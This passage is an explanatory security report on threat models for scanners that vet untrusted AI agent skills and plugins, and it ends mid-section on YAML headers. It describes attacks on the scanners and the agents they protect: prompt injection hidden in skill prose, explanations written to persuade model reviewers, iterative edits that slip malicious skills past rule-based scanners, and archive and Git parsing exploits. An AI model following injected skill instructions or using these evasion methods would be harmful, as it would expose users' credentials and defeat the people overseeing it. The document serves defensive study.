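# Threat models for analysing untrusted third-party agent skills and plugins

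## What skills and plugins are, and how analysis tools read them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling online services. Skills and plugins are packages that give an agent more abilities, much as extensions do for a web browser, and almost anyone can write and publish one. Analysis tools read these packages, usually before installation, to catalogue them, summarise them or judge whether they are safe. Tools that judge safety are called scanners. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced skills on 16 October 2025, and according to *Agent Skills* (Cano Gabarda, 2026), many other agents now support them.

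### Inside a skill

A skill is a folder, and the format's public definition, Agent Skills' *Specification*, requires only one file in it, SKILL.md. That file starts with a header in YAML, a plain-text notation for named fields, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The header must give a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. It may also include a licence, compatibility notes, free-form metadata and, as an experimental feature, a list of pre-approved tools. The format sets no rules for the instructions. By convention, code goes in a folder called "scripts", further documentation in "references", and templates, images and data in "assets", but the author may include any other files.

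An agent loads a skill in steps. At startup, the name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. When a request seems to match a description, the model reads the rest of SKILL.md. It opens reference files and runs scripts only when the instructions call for them, so an idle skill uses only about 100 tokens (word fragments). When the agent runs a script, it receives only the output, and the code never enters the model's context. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation presents this as an efficiency, but it also means that the model can't apply any caution to the code, and that the analysis tool may be the only thing that ever examines it.

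### What a plugin adds

A plugin bundles several components. Anthropic's list for Claude Code, its coding agent, includes skills, definitions of helper agents, hooks and MCP servers. A hook is a command that Claude Code runs at a fixed point in its work, such as after every edit, without a model having to decide to run it. An MCP server is a program or remote service that offers tools to the agent through the Model Context Protocol. If the server is remote, the plugin may hold little more than its address, and the server's code runs elsewhere. A plugin can also include settings, but Claude Code applies only two of the possible keys and ignores the rest.

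A plugin can include a manifest, a small JSON file that names the plugin and can declare its components. Without one, Claude Code loads whatever components it finds in the standard locations. Under Anthropic's rules, the plugin's entry in the marketplace catalogue can also add skills and commands, and the entry's hooks for an event replace the plugin's own hooks for that event. So a tool that reads only the manifest, or even the whole plugin folder, can miss part of what will run.

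Skills, plugins and MCP servers submitted for analysis are all "extensions" in what follows.

### Whose authority an extension uses

Anthropic warns that "what the plugin runs, it runs as you". Kapner (2026) explains in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* that this gives a plugin access to the terminal, local files and environment variables, which are named values where programs often keep passwords and access keys. For OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, the security company Snyk (2026) adds email and chat accounts and a memory that lasts from one session to the next.

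A skill's network access depends on where it runs. Anthropic's API runs skills in a sandbox, an environment that restricts the files, network, system calls and resources a program can use, and this sandbox has no network access. In Claude Code, the same skill has the same network access as any other program on the computer.

Instructions can do as much harm as code. Prompt injection is text placed in data so that a language model treats it as an instruction, typically a hostile sentence in an email that an agent has to summarise. Skills are a harder case because, as Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILL-INJECT*, a skill file consists entirely of instructions. A defence that teaches the model to ignore instructions inside data therefore has no data to separate from them. Their example is a skill for making presentations that includes a line telling the agent to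 back up each document to a central server. The line is legitimate if the user's employer runs that server, but theft if the skill's author does. The wording can be identical in both cases, and it is usually all an analysis tool has. In their tests of agents built on the leading models of early 2026, up to 80% of such attacks succeeded.

### Marketplaces and the first campaigns

People find extensions in public marketplaces. ClawHub serves OpenClaw, and skills.sh lists more than a million skills. Claude Code's plugin marketplaces are catalogues that point to code held elsewhere, and anyone can set one up. In early February 2026, publishing on ClawHub required a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account. Snyk found no code signing or security review there. Daily uploads rose from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 by early February.

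On 2 February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) described hundreds of skills with malicious traits among the roughly 3,000 that the malware-scanning service had examined. One publisher was responsible for 314 skills, all malicious. They were presented as finance trackers, social media tools and the like, with setup instructions to download and run a program from elsewhere. The one that VirusTotal analysed in detail contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it. The harmful part was a paragraph of English, which is a large part of why tools now read a skill's prose as well as its scripts.

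Other firms reported different numbers for that first wave. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, cites Koi Security's count of 341 malicious skills and Bitdefender's rate of about 17%.

Snyk's *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count. It found at least one critical issue in 534 (13.4%) of the 3,984 skills examined as of 3 February 2026. An issue counted as critical if a detector flagged prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download. The detectors combined fixed rules with language models acting as judges. Suspicious downloads were by far the most common of the three on ClawHub, at 10.9% of skills.

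The 13.4% figure is the share of ClawHub skills that an automated system flagged, not the share that was malware. The team confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, about 2% of the total. They did not have time to check every flag, so the true figure could well be higher, but they also counted a malicious skill again each time somebody republished it under a new name. The safest conclusion is that malicious skills were common enough for an ordinary user to run into one. Eight of the 76 were still available to install when the report came out.

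ClawHub responded by screening every skill, first with VirusTotal and its own ClawScan. That helped, but between February and May, Unit 42 found five more harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* covered a case from Zenity Labs in which attackers cloned existing skills and added malicious code later; one family had reached 1.7 million downloads. In November, the security firm AIR Security counted 487 public code repositories carrying a kit that installs a Windows trojan, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). Most were forks, meaning copies of another repository. One of the malicious skills was still listed on skills.sh, with a pass from each of three security audits.

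### The stages of an analysis

Analysis tools differ a good deal, but most of them perform some subset of the same steps in the same order.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch | A link, a file path or a name in a marketplace | The package as raw data, often with its publisher and version |
| Unpack | An archive or repository | A tree of files |
| Parse | The files | Header fields, text, the structure of each script, lists of hooks and servers |
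| Match rules | The parsed content and a set of rules | Findings, each with a severity and a location |
| Ask a model | The extension's text, the tool's own instructions, often the earlier findings | A summary or a verdict |
| Run | The extension, inside a sandbox | A record of files opened, connections made and programs started |
| Report | Everything found so far | A score, a verdict or a page of explanation |

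Fetching limits what the later stages of analysis can find. The crawler that supplied the data for *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026), a study of ClawHub, skipped files that were not text or were too large, and recorded the reason each time. Without such records, someone reading a clean report cannot tell its coverage, meaning which part of the package the tool examined.

Parsing turns a file's characters into a structure, such as a syntax tree for a Python script, which distinguishes a command that the script executes from the same word in a comment. Rules then check the text, the tree or both. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, one of the scanners that ClawHub uses, has 64 patterns in 16 categories. Some match suspicious phrases, and some match calls that start other programs. Others do taint tracking, which follows sensitive data from where a script reads it to where the script sends it. An optional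 stage then uses a model to assess context and intent, filter out findings that look like false alarms and write an explanation for the user.

Nothing in the extension has run up to this point. Static analysis examines files without running them. Dynamic analysis runs the extension in a controlled environment and records what it does. SkillSpector does only static analysis.

The report reduces these findings to a score or verdict that a person or another program can act on. SkillSpector adds 50 points for a critical finding, 25 for a high one, 10 for a medium one and 5 for a low one, multiplies by 1.3 for executable scripts, and advises against installation above 50. A single critical finding in an executable script scores 65, which is enough for SkillSpector to advise against installation. When ClawHub introduced its screening, it automatically approved skills that VirusTotal rated "benign"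 and warned users about those rated "suspicious", as described in The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), so no person had to review a skill before it went live.

An analysis tool can flag a harmless extension (a false positive) or pass a harmful one (a false negative). The documentation for OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), which runs several scanners on the same skill, includes an example of a false negative. Its sample run uses a demonstration skill from the security firm Trail of Bits that offers to summarise a data file but also prints every environment variable. SkillSpector scored the skill 31 out of 100 and advised caution, while Cisco's scanner found nothing and rated it safe.

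### The main kinds of tool

- A rule-based scanner applies fixed patterns and gives the same answer every time for the same files. ClawScan Static, the text scanner built into ClawScan, is an example.
- A hybrid scanner puts a model stage after the rules. SkillSpector works this way when its operator connects it to a language model, and as a plain rule-based scanner otherwise.
- A pure model reviewer gives the extension to a language model and asks what it does. VirusTotal's Code Insight had Google's Gemini 3 Flash read the whole skill, starting from SKILL.md and going on to any scripts it refers to.
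- A hash lookup reads no meaning at all. It computes a fingerprint of the package and checks whether a database already has a verdict for it. OpenClaw describes how ClawHub does this with VirusTotal: it packs the files with consistent compression and timestamps, computes the fingerprint, and uploads the package for fresh analysis if the database has no match. Changing a single character gives a new fingerprint, so a lookup recognises only what somebody has analysed before.
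- A runtime auditor runs the extension and watches. SkillScan, a small open-source tool, does this in a Docker container, a common way to isolate a program, after a round of rules and a round of model review.

Marketplaces combine these tools. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) reports that by November 2026, ClawHub was using SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and its own detector, while skills.sh relied on products from Snyk, Socket and Gen. Combining scanners is sensible because they often disagree. In the dataset of 67,453 skills that Koc (2026) assembled for *ClawHub Security Signals*, a single scanner accounted for 81.9% of the flagged skills.

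### One author for all the input

Adding a scanner provides another verdict, but all the scanners examine material supplied by the extension's author. The author chooses the file names, the archive layout, the header, the scripts and their comments. The author also writes the prose that the model reviewer reads and decides how the program behaves in the sandbox. Any text that the report quotes from the extension also comes from the author.

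The operator supplies the rules, the instructions to the model and the database of known fingerprints, but a single, possibly hostile party wrote the skill or plugin being analysed. The tool usually has little independent evidence to check it against. Marketplace statistics are unreliable for this purpose, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can inflate download counts, and they saw malicious skills with large ones.

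## Who attacks an analysis tool, what they control and what they want

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what they can and cannot do, and what the defender wants to protect. For an analysis tool, the attacker is whoever wrote or last changed the extension. According to Adversa AI, a security firm that attacked eight open-source skill scanners, that could be a marketplace publisher, somebody who has compromised an honest maintainer, or a contributor to a company's shared skill repository. Any of them can attack by getting somebody to install one file, without needing a password or prior access to the victim's network.

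### What the attacker controls

The attacker controls the submitted files and can also control remote content that those files refer to, such as a web page, a software package or an MCP server. Remote content can change after the analysis, and its owner can send one version to the tool and another to users. If the tool is open source, the attacker can read its rules and the instructions it gives to its model. The attacker can also edit a rejected extension and resubmit it.

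At the start, the attacker does not control the computer that runs the tool, the tool's rules or its model. But a flaw in the code that unpacks or parses files can let the attacker take over that computer, and after that nobody can rely on anything the tool reports.

Published threat models differ on whether to include remote content. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has unlimited computing power and has read the scanner's rules, prompts and lists of trusted items, but who can act only through the skill package. It counts a skill as malware only if the harm comes entirely from the package's own contents. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can change only the text within the skill, but who can also register a software package in a public registry. The skill then nudges a coding agent towards that software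 package during ordinary work, so the harmful code is never in the skill. Analysis tools face both kinds of attacker, so their threat model has to include remote content.

Some scanners are designed for a different attacker. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) assumes that the attacker controls web pages or other material that an agent handles while using a skill, but can't modify the skill. That assumption is reasonable for finding carelessly written skills, but it leaves out the author who writes a skill to deceive the scanner. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) includes that author and treats attacks on the scanner as a separate threat.

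### What the defender protects

The defender has six things to protect, and each has a matching goal for the attacker.

- A correct verdict: the attacker wants the tool to rate a harmful extension as clean. Vulnerability databases now record some failures of this kind as security flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-84809* (2026) describes how Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard skipped compiled Python files, so a skill could pair innocent source code with harmful compiled code and still get a safe verdict. The entry gives the flaw a severity of 7.1 out of 10, with a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality or availability.
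- Availability: the attacker wants no verdict at all, either to disrupt the service or because the defender treats silence as approval.
- The host, meaning the computer that runs the tool: the attacker wants to execute code on it. Snyk warns that its Agent Scan executes the commands in any MCP configuration it scans, because it has to start a local server to find out what tools the server offers.
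- Credentials and private files: the attacker wants to steal them. Scanners often hold access keys of their own. The pkg.go.dev page for ClawScan lists settings for keys to Snyk, Socket, VirusTotal, OpenAI and Anthropic.
- The model budget: the attacker wants to run up the bill. As Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) explains, a large skill can exhaust a model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, and make scanning prohibitively expensive. Operators save money with weaker models and truncated input, which makes a false clean verdict more likely.
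- Whoever reads the report: the attacker wants to mislead them, or to use the report to deliver a harmful link or instruction. The reader may be another program.

An attacker can sometimes reach an analysis tool without submitting an extension, so a threat model that covers only hostile extensions would miss some attacks. Cisco's Skill Scanner has an optional server that accepts requests over a network. In February 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-26057* (2026) reported that the server was listening on more network interfaces than it should. Anyone who could reach it could exhaust its memory or upload files without logging in.

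### Where each attack enters

A trust boundary is a point where data controlled by one party enters a component that another party relies on. Every stage of an analysis has one. The table gives the worst likely outcome at each stage and the control that limits it most. One of the controls, a deterministic floor, is a set of fixed-rule findings that a model's verdict cannot remove or downgrade.

| Stage | Attacker's input | Worst outcome | Main control |
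| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch | Links, redirects and repository addresses | The tool requests private addresses inside the defender's network | A restricted list of destinations |
| Unpack | File paths, links between files, compressed sizes | A file lands outside the working folder and later runs | Path checks and size limits |
| Parse | Malformed headers, settings and scripts | Code execution in the parser, or a crash | Parsers that only read data, with time and memory limits |
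| Match rules | Content arranged to avoid the rules, or placed in files the tool skips | False clean verdict | A record of coverage, with unread files counted against the extension |
| Ask a model | Prose, comments and descriptions | False clean verdict, or a misleading summary | A deterministic floor, and a model reviewer without tools or secrets |
| Run | Scripts, hooks and MCP servers | Escape to the host and theft of data | A disposable sandbox without real credentials |
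| Report | File names and quoted passages | Harmful content reaches the reader's browser or agent | Quoted text displayed as inert text |

### A worked example

Suppose a stranger offers a skill that drafts release notes, the list of changes that accompanies a new version of a program. The archive contains a SKILL.md file, a Python script that collects recent changes from the project's history, and a declaration of an MCP server that looks up bug reports. The server declaration makes this a plugin, strictly speaking. The instructions also link to a web page with a recommended style for the notes. Each component has a legitimate purpose.

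The first risk is that unpacking a hostile archive can write files on the host outside the working folder if the unpacking code doesn't check the paths inside the archive. The code can prevent this by working out each file's final location before writing it and refusing any file that falls outside the folder.

The script has to read the project's files and start the version-control program, so a rule that flags either action will flag both honest and hostile versions. To tell them apart, the tool has to find out where the data goes. The archive might also include a compiled copy of the script, and a tool that reads only the source could then be analysing code that never runs. The operator can reject compiled files or count them as unread.

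An attacker can use SKILL.md to explain what the rest of the skill is for, and a model reviewer may accept the explanation. Trail of Bits built a skill that redirected software downloads to an outside server and described this as normal company configuration. Cisco's scanner, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the skill safe, though it could not check whether the company or its network existed.

An analysis tool that starts a plugin's declared MCP server to list the server's tools has already run the attacker's command, but the declaration alone reveals little about what the server does. Anthropic's scanning service for business customers, described in *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, scans the skills and hooks inside a plugin but not MCP servers.

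None of the scanners in Adversa AI's survey downloads linked pages. Downloading the linked style guide would help only a little, since the page's owner could change it the next day. It is safer to ask the publisher to put the style guide in the archive, where the tool can read it and the text can't change without a new version.

Suppose the files in the archive are harmless and only the page is hostile. A tool that reads every file will correctly find nothing. If it reports "clean", the user will probably assume the page is safe too. To be accurate, the tool would have to report that it found nothing in the files and did not examine the page.

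### The same flaw in three settings

How much a flaw matters depends on where the tool runs. Take a tool that starts the release-notes skill's server without any isolation.

On a developer's laptop, the command runs with the developer's access to source code, passwords and company systems, so one careless scan can do as much harm as installing the skill. Snyk's tool therefore shows the command and asks for consent before it starts each local server, and Snyk recommends a sandbox for unfamiliar configurations. In an automated build, nobody can answer the prompt, so the operator has to switch it off. Snyk tells users to do that only when they have verified every command.

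A marketplace's server handles submissions from every publisher and issues the verdicts that users rely on, though it holds no developer's files. An attacker who took it over might be able to approve other harmful extensions, which could then harm people who never installed the release-notes skill.

Researchers who crawl skills in bulk routinely collect hostile ones. Koc's dataset includes 206 skills that ClawHub rated malicious. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) describes a scan of more than 50,000 skills on ClawHub, and nobody can approve each command by hand at that scale. The machine may hold few personal files, but code from one skill could alter the results for all the others. The crawl also collects other people's secrets. Koc's team removed 387 apparent passwords and keys before publishing the data.

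Isolating skills from one another solves much of the crawler's problem. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026), a study of attacks spread across several skills, gave its scanning agent one skill at a time in a clean container and destroyed the container after each scan. However, this prevented the agent from seeing how the skills might work together, which was the weakness the study set out to test.

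The ranking changes if the flaw only produces a false clean verdict. One wrong verdict among tens of thousands barely changes the crawler's percentages. For the developer, it can lead to a compromised laptop, and for the marketplace, it can lead to a compromised laptop for every person who installs the skill.

### The arithmetic of trying again

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and revises an attempt until it passes. If each attempt independently has probability p of passing, the probability that at least one of n attempts passes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Against a scanner that stops 95% of attempts (p = 0.05), an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of getting through.

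The defender can reduce either number. Improving the scanner tenfold, to p = 0.005, cuts the 92% to 22%, and allowing only five tries with the original scanner cuts it to 23%. So limiting attempts can help as much as a much better scanner, provided that the attacker can't practise elsewhere.

Treating attempts as independent is a simplification that can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Some attacks will never work, however often the attacker repeats them. If half of all attacks pass 10% of the time and the other half never pass, the average is still 5%, but an attacker who picks one attack at random and tries it 50 times has only about a 50% chance of succeeding.

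Tests of agents against prompt injection show this effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for an older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The formula predicts a similar 38% after ten, but 99% after a hundred. In Anthropic's tests of the more recent Claude Fable 5.1, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extra checks for injected instructions switched on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, about 39 of the 40 scenarios should have had at least one successful attack, but 18 did. The tested agents were carrying out tasks rather than reviewing skills, but there is little reason to expect a reviewer's errors to be independent either.

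Learning from rejections has the opposite effect. If the first try has a 1% chance of success and the attacker learns enough from each rejection to add one percentage point to the next try's chance, the probability that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 43%, compared with 10% without learning. Ji and colleagues automated this learning with a program that rescans a skill after each edit and keeps the edit only if the number of findings falls and the skill still does its harm. The program got more than 80% of malicious skills past most of the rule-based scanners they tested.

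The value of p also changes as attackers find new methods. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a 2.0% chance of breaking Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts on one benchmark. Anthropic's later figures covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the same model's rate was 4.8%.

Anthropic points out that its test favours the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know exactly what system they face, and each failed attempt makes detection more likely. A downloadable scanner removes both obstacles, since the attacker can test against it privately as often as necessary and submit only the version that passes. Trail of Bits had a copy of Cisco's scanner to test against, and devised and built three of its four malicious skills in less than an hour. The fourth, which had to persuade a model, took a few hours of trial and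 error.

Keeping part of a scanner on a server makes it somewhat harder for attackers to test skills against it repeatedly. Snyk's scanner depends on an online service, and Snyk blocks accounts that use the standard version for large-scale scanning. A marketplace can also impose penalties. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* includes hidden listings, revoked access and bans. According to the same page, a publisher whose release ClawHub has blocked should download the scan results, fix the problem and upload a new version. Honest publishers need that feedback, but an attacker could also use it to revise a malicious release to avoid detection.

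A model's verdict can vary from one scan to the next, so an attacker could keep resubmitting the same skill until it passed by chance. Anthropic's scanning service prevents this by storing its results and returning the stored result for an unchanged skill, though it still runs a new scan after any edit.

### When an analysis does not finish

A scan can crash, time out, lose its connection or encounter a file it can't read. The tool fails open if it then lets the extension through, and fails closed if it holds the extension back.

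Mondoo's skillcheck, a program that looks up a skill's fingerprint in an online database, fails open on purpose so that a failed lookup doesn't interrupt a developer's work. Adversa AI found that it reports no problem when the database has no entry for a skill, when an error occurs and when there is no network. An attacker can get a malicious skill past a tool like this by preventing it from getting an answer, which is usually easier than causing it to get a wrong one.

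Missing results can also distort research. SkillSpector had results for only 14 of the 206 skills that ClawHub rated malicious, and it flagged all 14. Koc counts a failed or missing scan as "non-positive", which makes SkillSpector appear to have missed the other 192.

ClawHub fails closed in at least one case. It rejects any skill that contains compiled Python files until Tencent repairs AI-Infra-Guard, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*. This is usually a small inconvenience for honest publishers, because Python can regenerate most such files from the source.

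Failing closed, though, can let an attacker cause delays. ClawHub limits each diagnostic scan to 900 seconds. In a marketplace with that limit and ten scanning machines, an attacker who submitted 100 extensions, each built to run until the limit, would occupy all ten machines for two and a half hours while everybody else waited. Each scan may also use up model budget. In a shared repository, a contributor could block a colleague's release by adding a single file that the scanner can't process. Text that makes a model reviewer refuse to answer can have the same effect.

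Even a small skill can time out during a scan. One of ClawHub's diagnostic cases, a skill with a single 7,877-byte file, timed out in production. Punishing every publisher whose scan times out would therefore be a mistake. It would be fairer to hold back only the affected extension, limit how many unfinished scans a publisher can have at a time, and have a person review the cases that keep failing.

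Anthropic's service takes a middle course when Claude can't fully verify a skill. It returns "warn", and users can still use the skill after acknowledging a caution banner. That may suit a company whose staff know where the skill came from. A public marketplace has better reason to fail closed, since a new extension can usually wait a few hours and a mistake affects everyone who installs it. A researcher can neither warn users nor block the skill, and should count unfinished scans separately from clean ones.

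## Unpacking and parsing hostile files

An analysis tool has to unpack an extension and parse its files before it can assess them, so anyone who can submit a package can reach flaws in the unpacking and parsing code. Programmers had known about most of these flaws for years before skills existed, but many of the new skill tools repeated them in 2026.

### Paths that leave the working folder

A ZIP archive stores a name for each file, and the name can include folders. Two dots in a name mean "the folder above", so a name with enough of them leads out of the working folder, perhaps into the user's home folder. If a program joins the name to its working folder and writes the file without checking the result, the archive's author decides where the file goes. Security researchers call this Zip Slip. It can lead to code execution if the new file replaces one that the computer runs automatically,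 such as a login script.

OpenClaw had this flaw in its commands for installing skills, hooks and plugins. A crafted archive could write files with the current user's permissions, according to GCVE's *GHSA-V892-HWPG-JWQP* (2026). The attacker first had to persuade somebody to install the archive. If an analysis tool had the same flaw, the attacker would not need to persuade anyone, because the tool routinely opens archives from strangers.

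A dangerous path may also appear outside the archive's list of file names. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27008* (2026) describes another OpenClaw flaw, in which a field in the skill's header set the download folder and OpenClaw could accept a folder outside the permitted one. A path check therefore has to cover headers, manifests and settings too.

On 25 February 2026, Gen Agent Trust Hub, an auditor for skills.sh, failed a skill that was itself a scanner. Its *skill-scanner* (2026) reports that the scanner's web interface unpacked uploaded ZIP files without checking their paths, and calls this a critical flaw. That rating is probably too severe, because the code uses Python's standard ZIP extraction function, which has removed ".." components from file names since 2013. But the function sets no limit on size, so the scanner was still unsafe to use on untrusted archives. Four days earlier, the auditor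 had described the same path flaw in an unrelated skill that used the same function, but rated that skill safe (Gen Agent Trust Hub, *zip-handler*, 2026).

A third tool, covered in ClawHub's *skill-security-scanner-clean*, unpacks skill archives before validating them. ClawHub advises running it only on specific folders or sandboxed copies until the tool's author fixes this.

### Links to the analyst's own files

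A symbolic link is a small file that points to another path. Most programs that open the link read whatever it points to, so a link inside a skill can make them read a private file on the computer that analyses the skill.

The program skillctl copies skills between a shared library and a user's projects. Its copying code checked whether each entry was a folder using a function that doesn't follow links, so it treated links as files and passed them to a copying function that does follow links. GitLab's *GHSA-wx3m-whqv-xv47* (2026) explains that a malicious library could use this to copy the user's cloud credentials into a project as an ordinary-looking file. If the user later sent changes back to the library, the credentials went too. Another installer, skilo, had the same flaw with the same pair of functions, according to GitLab's *GHSA-6xx4-9wp6-65p7* (2026). A scanner with this flaw might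 leak credentials even if the user sends nothing back, since it may pass file contents to a model provider or quote them in a report.

Besides mishandling links, skillctl accepted any path in a settings file that teams commonly share, and it deleted the folder at that path before writing the new contents. If a maintainer accepted a single hostile change to that file, skillctl could delete any folder the maintainer could write to.

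After the first repair, skillctl's maintainer ran a wider audit with six AI agents in parallel, each on a different kind of threat, according to Fluid Attacks' *Lack of data validation*. The audit found five more flaws, which GitLab's *GHSA-74p7-6h78-gw8p* (2026) lists. Four of the agents independently found that Git could interpret a value from the settings file as a command-line option. Two of the other flaws involved unusual kinds of file.

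- A hard link is a second name for an existing file. It looks like an ordinary file, so a check for symbolic links misses it.
- A named pipe is a channel between two programs. Copying one can block forever, because the copying program waits for somebody to write to it. Some device files do the reverse and supply data without end, until memory runs out.

Checking the text of a path isn't always enough. OpenClaw's ZIP code compared the text of each destination with the permitted folder, but it followed links already in that folder, which could lead outside it. According to the security firm Miggo, OpenClaw now refuses links along the path, checks the resolved location (where the path really leads), and opens files without following links where the system allows it. GitLab's *GHSA-vhwf-4x96-vqx2* (2026) describes a later flaw, in which a local attacker could redirect a folder's path after OpenClaw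 checked it and before OpenClaw used it again. OpenClaw now resolves the path once and reuses the result.

The first fix in skillctl instead checks only the text of the path and looks for links at the moment of copying, because resolving a path creates the gap that OpenClaw had to close, as Fluid Attacks notes. Either approach can work. An analysis tool has an easier job than an installer, because it can create a new, empty folder that no other program can write to, and refuse every link. Nothing in the folder can then redirect a write, and the text of a path matches its real location.

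NVIDIA's scanner does part of this. According to *SkillSpector v2.9.4* (2026), since August 2026 it has rejected linked content and configured Git not to create links when copying a repository.

### Small archives that become large

A decompression bomb is a small archive that expands until it fills the disk or memory. DEFLATE, the usual compression method in ZIP files, replaces a repeated passage with a reference to an earlier copy. One reference can stand for at most 258 bytes, or 2,064 bits, and takes at least two bits, one for the length and one for the distance back. The maximum compression ratio is therefore about 1,032 to 1, so a 10 MB file can expand to about 10 GB.

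Nesting archives multiplies the compression ratio, so two layers could in theory reach about a million to one. The best-known example, 42.zip, is 42 KB and expands to about 4.5 million GB if a program unpacks every layer. A limit on nesting stops that attack, but in 2019 the researcher David Fifield showed how to get a similar effect without nesting by having many entries in one archive share the same compressed data. His 10 MB example expands to 281,000 GB in a single layer. No single entry exceeds DEFLATE's compression limit, so a tool has to check the total as well as each entry. The Python library safezip added a check for overlapping entries in March 2026, according to its *Release history and notes*.

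According to Cisco, its Skill Scanner allows a compression ratio of up to 100 to 1, three levels of nesting, 50 MB of unpacked data and 500 files. Palo Alto Networks' *Prepare a Skill Package for Upload* allows up to 500 MB unpacked for archives of up to 100 skills. Both companies' limits are generous for packages that are mostly text.

How a tool counts unpacked bytes matters more than the exact limit. A ZIP file declares the unpacked size of each entry, but the attacker controls that figure, so a safe tool counts the bytes as it extracts them and stops at the limit. Until version 1.1.3, py7zr, a Python library that reads the 7z archive format, did not check the size during extraction. The same release fixed a path flaw and a routine whose running time grew with the square of a number in the archive.

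OpenClaw limited the size of archives and checked them for special files, but .tar.bz2 archives went through separate code that did neither (GitLab, *GHSA-77hf-7fqf-f227*, 2026). The surest fix is to accept one format and convert nothing. If a tool has to accept several formats, it should run the same checks on all of them.

A tool should also count any package that exceeds an extraction limit as unanalysed. If it analyses the first 500 files and then reports as usual, an attacker can make the harmful file the 501st. Cisco's scanner reports a critical finding for a suspicious compression ratio, but for too many files or too much data, its documentation lists only "Extraction stops".

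### Repositories that act during a clone

Many skills come from Git repositories. Tools usually fetch a repository by cloning it, which copies the files and their history. Cloning is not supposed to run any code from the repository, but a series of flaws has allowed it to.

The most serious recent case involves submodules, which are references from one repository to another. A recursive clone fetches both repositories. If a submodule's path ended in a carriage return, an invisible character, Git wrote the path to its settings but dropped that character when reading it back, and could then put the submodule in the wrong folder. GitHub's *Git security vulnerabilities announced* explains that, combined with a symbolic link, this let an attacker run code through a Git hook. David Leadbeater, who discovered the flaw, warns in dgl.cx's *CVE-2025-48384* (2025) that programs with Git built in, such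 as GitHub Desktop, also need updates. BeyondMachines' *CISA warns of active exploitation of Git flaw* reports that the US cybersecurity agency warned that attackers were already using the flaw.

Git's developers fixed a second cloning flaw at the same time. A server can offer part of a repository as a separate download, called a bundle, and a hostile server could make Git write the bundle anywhere on the user's computer. GitHub's *Git clone vulnerability announced* describes an earlier flaw that let a repository run code during a clone through the filters Git uses for large files. That flaw worked only on file systems that support links and ignore case in file names.

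Operators who can't update Git can reduce the risk by cloning without submodules and turning off automatic bundle downloads. A tool that doesn't need the history can download one version as an archive instead of cloning, then run the archive checks on it. Both methods leave out the submodules' contents, which the tool has to record as unread.

A repository's local settings are dangerous too, since they can specify a command for Git to run during routine operations. The threat feed CraftedSignal reports that several coding agents ran such commands automatically and without a sandbox. An ordinary clone doesn't copy local settings, but an archive can include them in the hidden `.git` folder. If a tool unpacks that archive and runs an everyday Git command inside it, perhaps to find out the version, it may also run the attacker's command. The tool should delete the `.git` folder before running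 Git there.

### Cisco's upload server, and the affected versions

An upload service can be vulnerable before it opens any archive. The exposed server in Cisco's Skill Scanner let strangers choose the folder for the files they uploaded. The server is off by default, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-26057 Detail*. OSV's *GHSA-ppfx-73j5-fhxc* (2026) credits Richard Tweed with finding and repairing the flaw. Cisco's fix makes the server accept connections only from the computer it runs on unless the operator changes the setting.

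OSV rates the severity of this flaw at 6.5 out of 10, with no effect on availability, although its description includes exhausting the server's memory. NIST later rated it 9.1, with a high effect on both availability and file integrity. The higher score fits the description better, at least for people who had turned the server on.

| Software | Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
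| Cisco Skill Scanner | Upload server open to the network | 1.0.1 and earlier | 1.0.2 |
| skillctl | Links, unchecked paths | 0.1.0 and 0.1.1 | 0.1.2 |
| skillctl | Hard links, pipes, Git options | Before 0.1.3 | 0.1.3 |
| skilo | Links | 0.5.0 to before 0.11.1 | 0.11.1 |
| OpenClaw | Archive paths | 2026.1.16-2 to before 2026.2.14 | 2026.2.14 |
| OpenClaw | Link in the destination folder | 2026.2.21-2 and earlier | 2026.2.22 |
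| OpenClaw | Missing limits for .tar.bz2 | Before 2026.3.2 | 2026.3.2 |
| py7zr | Missing size limit | 1.1.2 and earlier | 1.1.3 |
| Git | Submodule path | All versions before the July 2025 fixes | 2.50.1, with repairs for older series |

Snyk (2025) lists the repaired releases in Git's older series, from 2.43.7 to 2.49.1.

### Headers that expand or run code

Once the files are on disk, the tool has to read them, usually starting with the YAML header of SKILL.md. YAML lets an author label a value and refer to it later with an alias. Suppose a header defines one short text, then a list of ten aliases to it, then a list of ten aliases to that list, and so on for nine levels. The header fits in under 1 KB, but when expanded it contains 10^9 copies of the text, which take up 10 GB if the text is ten characters long.

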